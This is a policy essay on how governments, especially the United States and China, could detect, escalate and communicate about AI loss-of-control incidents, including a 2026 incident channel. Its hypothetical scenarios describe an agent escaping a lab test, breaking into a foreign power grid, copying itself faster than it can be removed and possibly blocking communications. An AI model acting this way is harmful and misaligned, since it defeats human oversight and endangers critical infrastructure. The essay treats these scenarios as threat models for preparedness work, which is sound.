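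*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate, and experts disagreed about which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks.

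Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular drills. California has since introduced reporting rules and some protection for whistleblowers. The damage thresholds in existing laws and proposals differ widely, from $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act to $1.4 billion on Apollo Research's scale. Neither these thresholds nor the warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose determine when one government should alert another.

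*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria that officials would apply in sequence. It stresses that governments have to escalate early enough for cooperation to be useful, and it describes testing the criteria against real incidents. But a long checklist can miss real emergencies. If an incident had to meet all eight criteria, and officials judged each one correctly 90% of the time, they would recognize a real emergency only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), assuming independent mistakes.

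Governments could reduce this risk by setting a lower threshold for sharing information than for drastic action. A government could warn another as soon as it learned that an agent had broken into a system there. It could declare an emergency if the agent was also copying itself faster than people could remove it, or interfering with something that lives depend on. Under that rule, the Medicare breach would have called for a warning but not an emergency declaration. Warnings would sometimes be wrong, so a warning should commit the government that receives it to little more than checking its systems.

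Countries are also making plans separately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's preparations, including a September 2025 guide from a national standards committee on security emergencies in generative AI services. If two countries define an emergency differently, one may see no reason to notify the other of an incident that the other would consider an emergency.

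### What an incident channel must carry

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and enters the control system of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators find American server addresses and signs of an American model. They might find the same evidence if American intelligence had ordered the attack. A direct channel between the two governments could help them to tell the difference. The American message should include:

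- which model the agent uses, who was running it and when it escaped;
- the server addresses, stolen log-ins and other traces that would help China find its copies;
- what the American government is doing to stop the agent, such as taking the model offline;
- what it would like China to do, such as blocking certain addresses and keeping its logs;
- any American precautions that might look like preparations for war, such as disconnecting military networks;
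- how to reach an official who can answer questions at any hour.

The flaw that let the agent in is harder to share. China would need to know about it to protect other power stations, but could use it to attack American ones. The United States could repair its own systems before telling China about the flaw or, if that would take too long, recommend a setting that blocks the attack without explaining it.

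China would have good reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a rogue agent. How much the message should reassure China depends on how likely a real attacker would be to send it. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 30% chance that the agent is acting alone. They expect such a message in 80% of real accidents but after only 10% of deliberate attacks. Once it arrives, the chance that the agent is acting alone rises to:

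(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

If they expected the same message after 60% of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to only about 36%. The message therefore has to include something an attacker wouldn't want to give away. A list of every known copy is useful because China can use it to cut off the agent and end the attack. A warning that arrives before China has noticed anything is also more convincing than an explanation sent afterwards. Taking a popular model offline for all its customers would be costly, and China could check that it had happened.

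The channel also has to keep working if the agent has entered ordinary communications networks, as participants in RAND's exercise feared. It therefore needs a separate line that the agent can't easily block, and digital signatures that make messages harder to forge. The people at each end need help from engineers who understand the evidence. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers channels between technical experts and policymakers essential, and recommends preparing crisis tools in advance so that governments don't have to improvise.

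### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and no other for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The break-ins that became public that summer made the subject more urgent. In September the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, called for a serious conversation between the two countries about losing control of advanced AI.

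Economic officials from both countries then met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and would hold another round of talks by November. Wu (2026) adds in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

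*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that refers to "SI incidents" and a Chinese statement that refers to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two phrases probably mean the same thing. But an official could read the American phrase as excluding an agent that had broken into a port but wasn't superintelligent. The two governments should agree on what the phrase covers before an incident happens.

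At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule could help in a crisis by giving someone a chance to read a warning before a military system responded.

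The September agreement was to establish a channel, so the channel may not have been working by December. The announcement doesn't specify which office would answer a call, what kinds of incident would require one, or any deadline. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the leaders alone produces "a channel rather than a process". A process needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. The two governments could start by sending each other test messages about an invented incident and timing how long a qualified engineer takes to reply.

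A channel between two countries also doesn't help other countries. OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare breach, for example, went to a public inbox. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already requires its members to have a contact point available at all hours to help with investigations. The United States and Australia both belong to it and could use those contacts to send warnings about agents, but China isn't a member.
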